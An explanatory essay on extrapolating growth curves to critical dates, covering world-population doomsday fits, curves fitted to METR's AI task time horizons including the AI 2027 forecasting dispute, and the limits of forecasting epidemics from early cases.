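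The 7% scatter probably understated the uncertainty in the data too. For the year 1 the curve gives 95 million people, while *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) gives about 300 million. Roodman used a published uncertainty of ±75% for that year and ±25% for 1700. When figures this uncertain lie within 7% of a smooth curve, they may not be independent. Johansen and Sornette note that statisticians produce the figures for past centuries with some kind of regression model, so a curve fitted to those figures is partly fitted to that model.

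### Charlemagne, Elizabeth I and Napoleon

To support their date, von Foerster and colleagues calculated that, with the formula and the population figures available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The team put its own accuracy at about 10 years.

Most of this improvement comes from having less time left. Around 800, when Charlemagne became emperor, an error of 300 years was 24% of the time remaining. The error was 26% for Elizabeth at the end of her reign, about 13% for Napoleon, and about 15% for the paper itself. If a forecast's error is a fixed share of the time remaining, the forecast will seem to keep improving even if the method doesn't.

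The comparison is also circular. No one could measure how close Napoleon's date would have been to the real doomsday, so the paper compared it with its own 1960 estimate. The data sets overlap too, because Napoleon's would have included everything in Charlemagne's. The exercise amounts to trimming the end of one series and refitting, so the differences between the dates are a refit spread.

The agreement between the fitted dates is still good evidence that the growth rate had been rising up to 1958. On the curve, the time remaining until doomsday equals k divided by the growth rate. If the population had always grown at a constant rate, the calculated time remaining would always have been the same, and doomsday would have moved one year later every year. The agreement does not show how long the growth rate would keep rising.

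*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020. By the same rule, with k at 0.99, the 1968 rate implies 47 years remaining and a doomsday in 2015. The 2020 rate implies 94 years remaining and a doomsday in 2114, 99 years later than the 1968 rate implied.

### Later dates

Other researchers have since fitted similar curves to longer or newer data. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues report that exponents between 0.7 and 1 appeared in the literature as more population figures became available. They add that fitting data far from the date when the curve becomes infinite inevitably gives large errors in the parameters, even when the curve seems to match the data well.

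Johansen and Sornette, who also worked on the log-periodic crash model, fitted world population up to 1998. When they left the date of infinite population free, they found the problem "highly degenerate", with many solutions whose typical errors differed by at most a few percent. A plain power law gave 2078 with an exponent of 1.9. Adding log-periodic oscillations gave 2056, and a second solution gave 2079.

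To get a range, they repeated the fit on seven altered versions of the data, made by removing the first one, two or three points, removing the last one, two or three, or adding a point for 1999. Of the eight fits, including the original, seven gave dates within 2052 ± 10. They set aside the eighth, which used data only up to 1970 and gave clearly different results. The ±10 years is therefore the spread of the fits with the most discrepant one excluded, and its coverage is unknown.

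It also leaves out 2078, the year predicted by their plain power law. On that curve, the population more than doubles between 1999 and 2026, but it actually grew by about 38%.

They took the date to mark an abrupt change to a new regime, not an infinite population. The change might bring a severe recession, a society living in balance with nature or the settlement of other planets. They knew that growth had already peaked around 1970, about 80 years before their date. But they argued that real systems always round off a mathematical infinity, and that 80 years was only 4% of the 2,000 years of data.

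By that standard the 1960 forecast would also be a success, since growth peaked 59 years before 2027, or 3% of the span. If a slowdown decades before the predicted date confirms a forecast, it is hard to think of a result that would count against it.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, fitted a hyperbola, the same curve with k = 1, to the data from 1700 onwards and got a singularity in 2030. He found that 1/N stopped following a straight line in the 21st century. He then replaced the hyperbola with a curve that stays finite and predicted that the population will peak in 2030. The new curve peaks exactly where the old one became infinite, so the peak date depends on the same extrapolation.

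Roodman modeled world economic output instead of population, starting from 10,000 BCE. As in the 1960 model, the growth rate rises with size, but he added random shocks, so events like the Black Death can delay growth. The fitted model gives a probability for each possible future. He had hoped randomness would make an infinite economy merely possible, but in the fitted model it was almost certain. The median year for the economy to become infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side.

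The 16 years is twice the standard error of the median year, so it covers only the uncertainty in the fitted parameters. It does not include the random shocks, which could bring the infinite year earlier or later than the median, or the chance that the model has the wrong structure. Roodman's own variations show how much the median depends on the choice of data:

| Data | Median year |
|---|---|
| Output since the distant past, yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
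| The same, with one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| Output since 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2047 |
| The same, stopping in 2000 | 2031 |
| World population since 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2175 |

Adding 19 years of data, from 2000 to 2019, moved the date 16 years later, from 2031 to 2047. That is close to the one year per year that steady growth would produce. The population date of 2175 has a standard error of 48 years and is about 150 years later than the date von Foerster and colleagues got from the same kind of data.

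Roodman also tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given year and comparing its forecast with the actual figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was far above the middle of the forecast range, and output since 1990 was low in it. If the model were right, the figures would be spread evenly across the range, without such runs. So the 95% range comes from a model that this test shows to be systematically wrong, and in recent decades the error has been in the direction that makes the date too early.

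Like Johansen and Sornette, he did not take the infinity literally. He thought it suggested that the human economy is unstable over the long run and could either surge, most plausibly through artificial intelligence, or collapse if it exhausts its natural resources. That reading does not rely on the year 2047, so it does not depend on the parameter that the data determine least well.

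## Curves fitted to the length of tasks that AI can do

In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, released a chart of the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Forecasters have since fitted several curves to the data. Some keep growing at a steady rate, some level off, and some become infinite on a particular date, as the 1960 population curve did.

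### How METR measures a time horizon

The suite behind the chart has about 230 tasks, according to METR, and they take people anything from one second to more than 20 hours. Most involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. For many tasks METR hired skilled people, timed them and averaged the successful times. For the rest, a researcher estimated the time. An AI model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

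chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The parameter h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h.

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, h was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes, so β was about 0.6. On that curve, the model has a 98% chance of completing a one-minute task, 81% for a one-hour task and 40% for a 24-hour task. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

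The intervals for these horizons are wide. METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In May 2026 METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours because it had too few tasks that long.

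The newest figures come from a longer task suite, which METR introduced on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are for tasks with answers that a computer can check. The models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

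### Why the horizon moves and the doubling time mostly doesn't

METR's intervals come from a bootstrap over task families, tasks and attempts. This covers the luck of which tasks happen to be in the suite, but it treats the human times as exact and the shape of the curve as correct. In its March 2026 note, METR tried other reasonable choices for the models it had then measured:

| Change in the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of recent models |
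|---|---|
| Remove a penalty on steep curves, included by mistake | up to 20% lower |
| Use a different shape of success curve | up to 35% lower |
| Leave out the tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others |
| Cap all human times at 8 hours | 10–15% lower |
| Correct for noise in the human times | perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

Most of these results stayed inside the published intervals. But nearly all the changes lowered the horizon, so the published figures for the strongest models were probably too high.

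Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks. When METR changed the model's record to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success and refitted the curve, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the record had improved. The curve has only two parameters, and the failures on easy tasks had forced it to be shallow. A shallow curve takes longer to drop to 50%, and with no tasks over 30 hours, there was little data at the far end to pull it down. So when a model is near the limit of the suite, h and β can compensate for each other, and a few one-minute tasks can change the estimated horizon by hours.

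A few long tasks can also change the estimate substantially. Removing the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of five machine-learning research tasks on which it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Only five of the suite's 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human times, according to METR (2026).

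The doubling time is much more stable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, including the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

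If every horizon is too high by the same factor, the line on a logarithmic chart is too high but its slope is correct. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 2.3-fold error shifts the date when AI reaches any given task length by only about four months.

However, an error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another distortion. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take humans longer are hardly any harder for AI. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

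### The exponential

A steady doubling time means exponential growth. METR's data from 2019 to 2025 gave a doubling time of 196 days, or about seven months. Models since 2024 have improved faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put the growth at about tenfold a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months, and forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure is also 3.6 months, so growth had not slowed by then.

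The exponential shape has held, but the older rate, a doubling every seven months, has given forecasts that were too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, calculated that this rate implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours and put her 80th percentile at 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and November's working week is about at her 80th percentile.

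### The hyperbola

If the doubling time has shortened once, it may keep shortening. Soon after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, a contributor to the web forum LessWrong fitted the curve from the 1960 population forecast to METR's series:

horizon = C ÷ (t_s − t)^q

Here t_s is the critical time, and the exponent q, which the contributor set by hand, plays the same role that k did for population. Each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last. A larger q makes that percentage smaller and moves the critical time later.

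| q | Each doubling shorter by | Month-long tasks (167 working hours) | Critical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | November 2025 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 29% | April 2026 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 21% | July 2026 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 16% | October 2026 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 13% | December 2026 | 11 December 2027 |

The data did not favour any of these dates. The fit kept improving as q rose, up to about 40. Each extra unit of q makes the date a little over six months later, so q = 40 would put it in the mid-2040s. The November 2026 date came from the contributor's decision to cap q at 3, which he made because he thought that an AI able to do month-long tasks should be within a few months of doing tasks of any length.

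The contributor originally claimed that the hyperbola fitted better than an exponential. Another LessWrong user, gjm, showed that this came from fitting the two curves differently. The contributor had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms, then scored both by their errors in hours. Fitting logarithms keeps percentage errors small but leaves large errors in hours for the longest horizons. When gjm fitted both curves to the horizons themselves, the exponential's total error fell from 1.29 to 0.107, about half the hyperbola's 0.209 at q = 2. The hyperbola also did much worse when both were fitted to logarithms. The contributor agreed and put a correction at the top of his post.

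Later measurements also count against the hyperbola. The first three critical times have passed, and AI still cannot do tasks of unlimited length. With q = 4, models should have reached month-long tasks in October 2026, but METR measured a horizon of about a week in November. For q = 5 to fit, the horizon would have to rise about fourfold by the middle of December. Larger values of q are still possible, but the curve becomes harder to distinguish from an exponential as q grows.

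### The sigmoid

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid, a curve that starts out like an exponential, grows fastest in the middle and then levels off. Using METR's 15 leading models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, they estimated that growth had been fastest on 6 June 2025. If so, progress was already slowing when that model came out.

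The sigmoid fitted by Ge and colleagues had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. METR had fitted its exponential to logarithms, so this comparison repeats the mismatch that gjm found. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and that their curve had more parameters.

The sigmoid also implies a ceiling, which is twice the curve's height at the point of fastest growth because the curve is symmetrical. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and Grok 4, from July, had 1 hour 50 minutes. The ceiling was therefore between three and four hours. Opus 4.5 was above that at 4 hours 49 minutes, although its interval reached below it. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, so all of it lies above the ceiling.

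A second model from Ge and colleagues held up longer. It multiplied two sigmoids, one for an AI model's basic ability and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning. It predicted that reasoning would improve fastest around 6 June 2026, and that the combined curve would stay close to METR's exponential until July and then flatten. But by November the horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months. Ge and colleagues had presented the plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast, and argued that experts should judge the next breakthrough rather than leave it to curve fitting. The early part of an S-shaped curve does not determine its ceiling, as the next section explains using epidemics.

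### When the data cannot choose

Comparing curves one pair at a time doesn't show whether any comparison could have determined which curve is right. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed METR's task results, up to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with a method from educational testing. The method estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI model together, so two tasks that take people equally long can differ in difficulty. The analysis then assumed four shapes for the growth of ability over time.

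All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts were years apart. One milestone was a horizon of 125 years of human work:

| Growth of the horizon | Average forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Accelerating (quadratic) | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Accelerating (power law) | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Levelling off | almost never reached | – |

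Each range assumes that its curve has the right shape. The real uncertainty also includes the choice of shape, which the data did not settle. According to the analysis, its ranges are also too narrow because they treat the human times as exact. For the exponential, the estimated doubling time was 4.3 months, with a range from 3.7 to 5.1.

The same analysis tried a curve with a critical time. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of values that the analyst finds plausible, and the data then narrow or shift that range. Here the data barely changed the range for the critical time, so the estimate mostly reflected the analyst's starting assumption.

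*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking essay from early 2026, shows the same thing happening in an ordinary least-squares fit. It fitted hyperbolas with a shared critical time to five measures of AI progress, including a test score, the price of using models and the number of papers on "emergent" AI behaviour. The best critical time was infinitely far away, because a hyperbola with a distant critical time is nearly a straight line, and a straight line fitted best. A computer search for the best date therefore returns the latest date it is allowed to try, so extending the search from 2050 to 2100 moves the answer from 2050 to 2100.

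Only the count of papers had a best date of its own, in 2034. Leaving out that series moved the fitted date to the end of the search range. Leaving out any of the others changed nothing. Some of the stock-market fits also ran into their search limits. Before trusting a critical time, it is therefore worth extending the search range and checking that the date doesn't change.

### How a small change in the doubling time sets the date

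The hyperbola has a simpler description that needs no exponent. Suppose the next doubling takes D months and each later one takes a fraction e less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

D + D(1 − e) + D(1 − e)² + … = D/e

With D = 5 months and e = 0.10, the doublings take 5 months, 4.5 months, 4.05 months and so on, and the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. Halving e doubles the wait, although it makes very little difference at first:

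| Each doubling shorter by | Time for the next four doublings | Time until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.2 months | 50 months |
| 5% | 18.5 months | 100 months |
| 2% | 19.4 months | 250 months |
| 0% | 20 months | never |

The 10% and 2% curves differ by about two months over the next four doublings, a sixteenfold rise. METR's intervals often extend a factor of two each way, which is a whole doubling, or several months. An analyst with a handful of new models would therefore struggle to distinguish these curves, even though their critical times are more than 16 years apart.

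Older data don't settle the values of D and e, because a change in one can offset a change in the other. At METR's average of seven months per doubling, ten doublings take 70 months. A next doubling of 3.7 months with e = 0.10 fits that total, and so does one of 5.2 months with e = 0.05. With the first pair, the task length reaches infinity after about 37 months, and with the second, after about 104. A shrinking doubling time is also only one explanation for the faster growth since 2024. Progress might have sped up once, when developers began training models to reason, and then continued at the new rate.

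The doubling time was estimated at 3.6 months both in early 2026 and in November, which is weak evidence for the second explanation. There was time for about three doublings between the two estimates, and if each had been 10% shorter than the last, the doubling time would have fallen to about 2.6 months. But both estimates are averages over many models, which would hide part of a steady decline, and METR changed its tasks between them.

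### The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. One forecast behind it extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon to estimate when AI could do the work of the best programmers at an AI company. The group called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

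The forecasters gave weight to both steady exponential growth and a faster version in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before (e = 0.10). They also used a second method, which started from AI scores on research tasks and estimated how long it would take to close the remaining gaps to real work. Both methods allowed for AI speeding up its own development, and the forecasters adjusted the results by judgement.

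In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a physicist, published a long critique. One objection was that the 10% had little support in theory or data, yet forced the horizon to infinity within a few years. The forecast depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve and barely on what AI can do today. With D = 5 and e = 0.10, going from 15-minute tasks to month-long ones takes 31 months. Starting from one-second tasks takes only 43 months, though that is twice as many doublings, and no starting point takes more than 50. With a constant doubling time of 5 months, the first two figures would be 47 and 96 months.

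The forecasters accepted some of the criticisms and changed their model, but they defended faster-than-exponential growth. Their main argument was that an AI that can do any task people can do, however long, has an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is ever built, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. They also thought that someone who can manage a month-long project needs few new skills to manage a two-month one, so later doublings should be easier.

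This argument gives a reason to expect e to be above zero eventually, but it does not establish when the shrinking starts or whether e is 0.10 or 0.02, which determine the date. Nor does titotal's objection show that steady doubling is right. METR's data in mid-2025 were compatible with both steady doubling and shrinking doubling times, so the forecasters had to use judgement. The model's precise-looking distribution of dates made that judgement easy to overlook.

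The time horizon soon fell behind the faster curve. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the AI 2027 line reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes that August. Opus 4.6, in February 2026, reached only about 70 minutes. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model that put the full automation of coding a few years later than the old one had.

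The forecasts then moved earlier again. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, the group wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress substantially. Before that update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only even odds of such AI arriving before 2029.

The group's main reason was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, which is a different kind of evidence from a curve fitted to time horizons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), completed five days before the update with unusual access to the company, concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own work probably accounted for most of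 the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that this was several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline.

Evidence of this kind bears directly on e. If AI shortens the next round of AI research, and the better AI that results shortens the following round by more, the doubling time shrinks. Researchers can measure this effect inside a laboratory without waiting for the curve to bend. But estimates of the speed-up are also uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR reported that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. A speed-up of 1.3 times and one of 3 times would imply very different values of e and therefore very different dates.

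## The size and peak of an epidemic forecast from early cases

An epidemic slows down when the disease runs out of people to infect, or when people change their behaviour. Early in an outbreak, health officials want to know how many people will fall ill in total and when cases will peak, so they can prepare enough hospital beds. Both answers depend on the slowdown, but the early data come almost entirely from the growth before it.

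### The ceiling of a logistic curve

The simplest model with a slowdown is the logistic curve, an S-shape like the sigmoid fitted to AI progress in the previous section. It has a growth rate r and a final size K. If C is the total number of cases so far, then

new cases per day = r × C × (1 − C/K)

While C is much smaller than K, the bracket is almost 1 and cases grow exponentially at the rate r. New cases peak when C reaches half of K, and then fall towards zero. The curve also has a simpler form. If E is the number of cases that uninterrupted exponential growth would have produced, then

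1/C = 1/E + 1/K

K therefore has little effect until E is a sizeable fraction of K. The table compares two epidemics that start with about 10 cases and grow at a rate of 0.2 per day, doubling every three and a half days.

| Day | Cases if K = 20,000 | Cases if K = 40,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74 | 74 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 531 | 539 | 1.3% |
| 23 | 948 | 971 | 2.4% |
| 30 | 3,357 | 3,665 | 9% |
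| 40 | 11,969 | 17,081 | 43% |
| 60 | 19,757 | 39,041 | 98% |

On day 23, cases stand at about 5% of the smaller ceiling, and doubling the ceiling changes the count by only 2.4%. A slightly different growth rate would hide most of that difference, and reporting errors are often larger than it. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub (2020), which collected forecasts from many research groups, noted that a change in how Texas reported probable deaths added over 600 deaths to the national count at once, close to a tenth of a week's deaths nationwide.

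The peak date changes much less than the final size. New cases peak on day 38 with the smaller ceiling and between days 41 and 42 with the larger one, because doubling K delays the peak by exactly one doubling time. But daily cases at the peak double, from 1,000 to 2,000.

Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, measured how much of an epidemic one has to see before its final size, K, can be estimated precisely. They simulated a nearly logistic outbreak with a final size of 20,000 and generated 500 noisy versions of it. They fitted the curve to increasingly long stretches of each series, from 20 time units to 90, and calculated a bootstrap 95% interval for each fit. The growth rate was well determined before the peak. The interval for K narrowed to less than a tenfold range only after 50 to 60 time units, near or beyond the peak. With noisier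 data, it could widen as the outbreak began to slow.

Karami and colleagues also fitted the curve to the 1918 influenza outbreak in San Francisco. They restricted K to between 28,310 and 30,000, a range based on the total for the whole outbreak, which nobody making a forecast partway through would have known.

Any ceiling estimated from the early part of an S-curve has this problem. For example, forecasts of peak oil that fit a logistic curve to past production are unreliable until production nears its peak, unless geologists can estimate the total recoverable oil separately.

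### Different epidemics with the same early growth

The SIR model describes how the slowdown happens. It divides the population into people who are susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). If s and i are the shares of the population that are susceptible and infected, then

new infections per day = β × s × i

recoveries per day = γ × i

Here β is the infection rate and γ is the recovery rate, so people stay infectious for 1/γ days on average. At the start, the susceptible share s is close to 1, so the infected share grows at the rate β − γ. Every pair of rates with the same difference gives the same early growth.

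The ratio β/γ, called the basic reproduction number or R₀, determines what happens later. It is the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. All three epidemics in the next table grow at a rate of 0.14 per day at first, doubling every five days.

| β | γ | Infectious period | R₀ | Infected at the peak | Infected in total | Days from 1% infected to the peak |
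|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.299 | 0.159 | 6 days | 1.88 | 13% | 76% | 36 |
| 0.21 | 0.07 | 14 days | 3 | 30% | 94% | 41 |
| 0.175 | 0.035 | 29 days | 5.01 | 48% | 99% | 46 |

The number of people ill at the peak varies almost fourfold, while the date of the peak varies by ten days. The dates assume that we know when 1% of the population has been infected. If doctors had detected only a tenth of infections, the real share would be 10% when the detected share reached 1%, and the peak would come more than two weeks sooner.

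The lowest and highest values of R₀ in the table come from a simulation that Melikechi, Young and colleagues describe in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* (2021). They simulated a city of 10 million people with β = 0.21 and γ = 0.07, roughly like New York before its lockdown in March 2020. They added noise to 120 days of new infections, by the end of which more than half the city had been infected, and fitted both rates. Over 1,000 repeats, the estimates lay close to a line along which β and γ rise together, and R₀ ranged from 1.88 to 5.01. The noise was heavy, exceeding the daily number of new infections until about day 85.

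The line follows from the early growth. Raising both rates by 0.01 raises total infections by about 5%, and the gap stays at 5% as the epidemic grows. The data would look the same if a slightly higher share of cases were reported. Raising β alone by 0.01 more than doubles the total after 80 days.

Melikechi and colleagues also calculated how often the best possible statistical test would fail to distinguish two pairs of rates. With 60 days of data, every infection recorded and 20% noise, the test would miss a change of 0.045 in both rates half the time. Raising both rates by that amount would turn an R₀ of 3 into 2.2, and lowering them would turn it into 6.7.

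They then fitted New York's reported cases from 29 February to 14 March 2020. The share of infections that doctors had detected was unknown, so they tried several values:

| Assumed share reported | β | γ | β − γ | R₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.69 | 19.03 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| 5% | 4.82 | 4.22 | 0.60 | 1.14 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.58 | 0.62 | 1.39 |
| 25% | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 3.58 |

The difference between the rates hardly varies, but if behaviour stays the same, about 6% of the city catches the disease at an R₀ of 1.03 and 97% at 3.58. The first row can be ruled out because a γ of 19 would mean that people are infectious for only 76 minutes.

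### Spain in March 2020

In a real epidemic, governments and individuals act long before the disease runs out of people to infect. The peak then depends on whether their measures are strong enough. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Predictability* with a version of the SIR model in which susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. Infections eventually fall if R₀ × p/(p + q) is below 1. Otherwise growth slows for a while and then continues at a lower rate.

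They fitted the model to Spain's official figures from 1 to 29 March. The country had closed its schools on 11 March and begun a strict lockdown on 14 March, and the curve of active cases was bending. A Bayesian fit gave a 26% chance that the measures would bring infections to a peak. The 95% range of forecasts ran from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth.

The peak came around 18 April. Events with a 26% chance happen about a quarter of the time, so this does not show that 26% was wrong. The government had also closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended, and Castro and colleagues thought this might have helped.

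They repeated the exercise with artificial data that had no errors. They chose a leaving rate p of 0.007 per day and a q of 0.062, for which infections never come under control. A fit to the growing phase still gave a wide range of forecasts, with a 3% chance of control. Exact data would in principle determine the rates, but a fitting method that allows for noise accepts every curve that comes close to the data.

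With the other rates unchanged, the epidemic is under control only if p is below about 0.0032. If p were 0.003 instead of 0.007, the number of active cases would be only 6% lower after 18 days, which is how long Spain's measures had lasted by 29 March. After 120 days, it would be about one-eighth as large.

Castro and colleagues concluded that nobody can precisely forecast an epidemic's turning point. Their evidence supports giving probabilities instead of a date, at least when an epidemic is close to the threshold. Even with data up to three weeks after the peak, the date when cases would fall below 1,000 was uncertain by about three months.

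### An American forecast that kept moving

On 26 March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington published its first forecast of COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The White House cited IHME's model more than any other, according to Dyer's *Covid-19*. The model fitted a bell-shaped curve to daily deaths in each state. IHME used deaths because case counts depended so heavily on testing.

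GeekWire reported that the forecast total of US deaths by early August had risen as high as 93,000 and fallen as low as 60,000 within a month. Johns Hopkins University had counted 156,668 deaths by the evening of 4 August, according to Medical Xpress' *US adds 1,300 virus deaths in 24 hours* (2020).

| Forecast published | Projected deaths | Range given | Contains 156,668? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,114 | 38,000–162,000 | yes |
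| 17 April | 60,308 | 34,063–140,381 | no |
| 27 April | 74,073 | 56,563–130,666 | no |
| 4 May | 134,475 | 95,092–242,890 | yes |
| 20 May | 143,357 | 115,378–207,364 | yes |

By 29 April the country had recorded 60,475 deaths, more than the total by August that IHME had projected on 17 April. The forecasts made up to the end of April were all between 60,000 and 93,000 deaths, and even the highest was only 59% of the eventual count, so their spread was a poor guide to their error.

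IHME (2020) attributed the drop in April to people in some states staying at home earlier than the model had assumed, as mobile phone data showed. The later rises had two causes. Daily deaths fell more slowly after the peak than they had risen, which a bell-shaped curve does not allow. States also began lifting restrictions that IHME had assumed would last at least until the end of May, as it acknowledged in *Why our COVID-19 total death projections for the United States more than doubled* (2020). On 4 May it combined the curve with a model of disease transmission, which IHME (2020) said would let it predict a resurgence if restrictions ended. Much of the jump was therefore model error, although early deaths would not have determined the total even with the right model. Shefrin (2020), in *The Psychology Underlying Biased Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths*, partly blamed optimism and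 overconfidence among forecasters and officials.

The ranges for the next day's deaths were also often too narrow. In *Learning as We Go*, Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) found that the next day's deaths fell outside the first model's 95% intervals in 51% to 76% of states, depending on the date. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) found that 45.7% of the predictions made for New York State from 24 to 31 March, covering the next two weeks, missed.

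After IHME revised the model in April, the next-day intervals contained the count in between 74% and 100% of states. Marchant and colleagues attributed this to much wider intervals, since the central predictions had not improved. Good coverage one day ahead is also no evidence of good coverage months ahead. The intervals for 17 April contained the count in every state, but the range for August that IHME published that day was too low.

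### Information from outside the case counts

If the early data determine β − γ, an independent estimate of either rate is enough to find the other. The recovery rate is usually the better choice, because it depends on the disease more than on how people behave. Doctors can estimate it by following patients. In the SIR model,

R₀ = 1 + growth rate × infectious period

With a growth rate of 0.14 per day, an infectious period of 10 days gives an R₀ of 2.4, and 20 days gives 3.8. Any error in the assumed period causes an error in R₀, and the fit to early cases is equally good with either period. An interval for R₀ that treats the period as known will also be too narrow.

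Another option is to count something besides new cases. When Karami and colleagues added the numbers of infectious and recovered people to their simulations, the recovery and incubation rates became much better determined. But somebody has to collect those numbers every day, and Spain stopped publishing its count of recoveries on 17 May 2020.

A forecaster needs to know what share of infections are fatal to estimate from deaths how many people have been infected. Antibody surveys help because they show how many people have already had the disease. IHME's *COVID-19 US Estimation Update 8/27/20* (2020) used such surveys and death counts from 41 locations to estimate the fatal share. The institute had previously used the lowest ratio of deaths to reported cases that it could find anywhere.

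Bergström, Favero and Britton (2026), in *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting*, proved that reported cases alone cannot separate the infection rate, the share of infections reported and the share of people immune at the start, even if the reports have no noise. For example, an epidemic with an R₀ of 1.9, 40% of infections reported and 30% of people already immune gives exactly the same curve of reported cases as one with an R₀ of 1.33, 28% reporting and no immunity. (The paper gives 1.14 and 24% for the second epidemic, but those values do not satisfy its own equations.) Reported cases come to 13% of the population in both, but total infections come to 32% in the first and 45% in the second.

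A survey resolves this. Bergström and colleagues simulated 100 outbreaks in a town of 10,000 and tested a random 1,000 people in each. Testing for immunity at the start gave an average R₀ of 1.88, with a standard deviation of 0.09. Testing at the peak to find what share of infected people had been reported gave 1.82, with a standard deviation of 0.29, because the sample contained few infected people. Both calculations used the final number of reported cases and treated the recovery rate as known, so they apply to epidemics that have ended. Bergström and colleagues left open how well they would work earlier.

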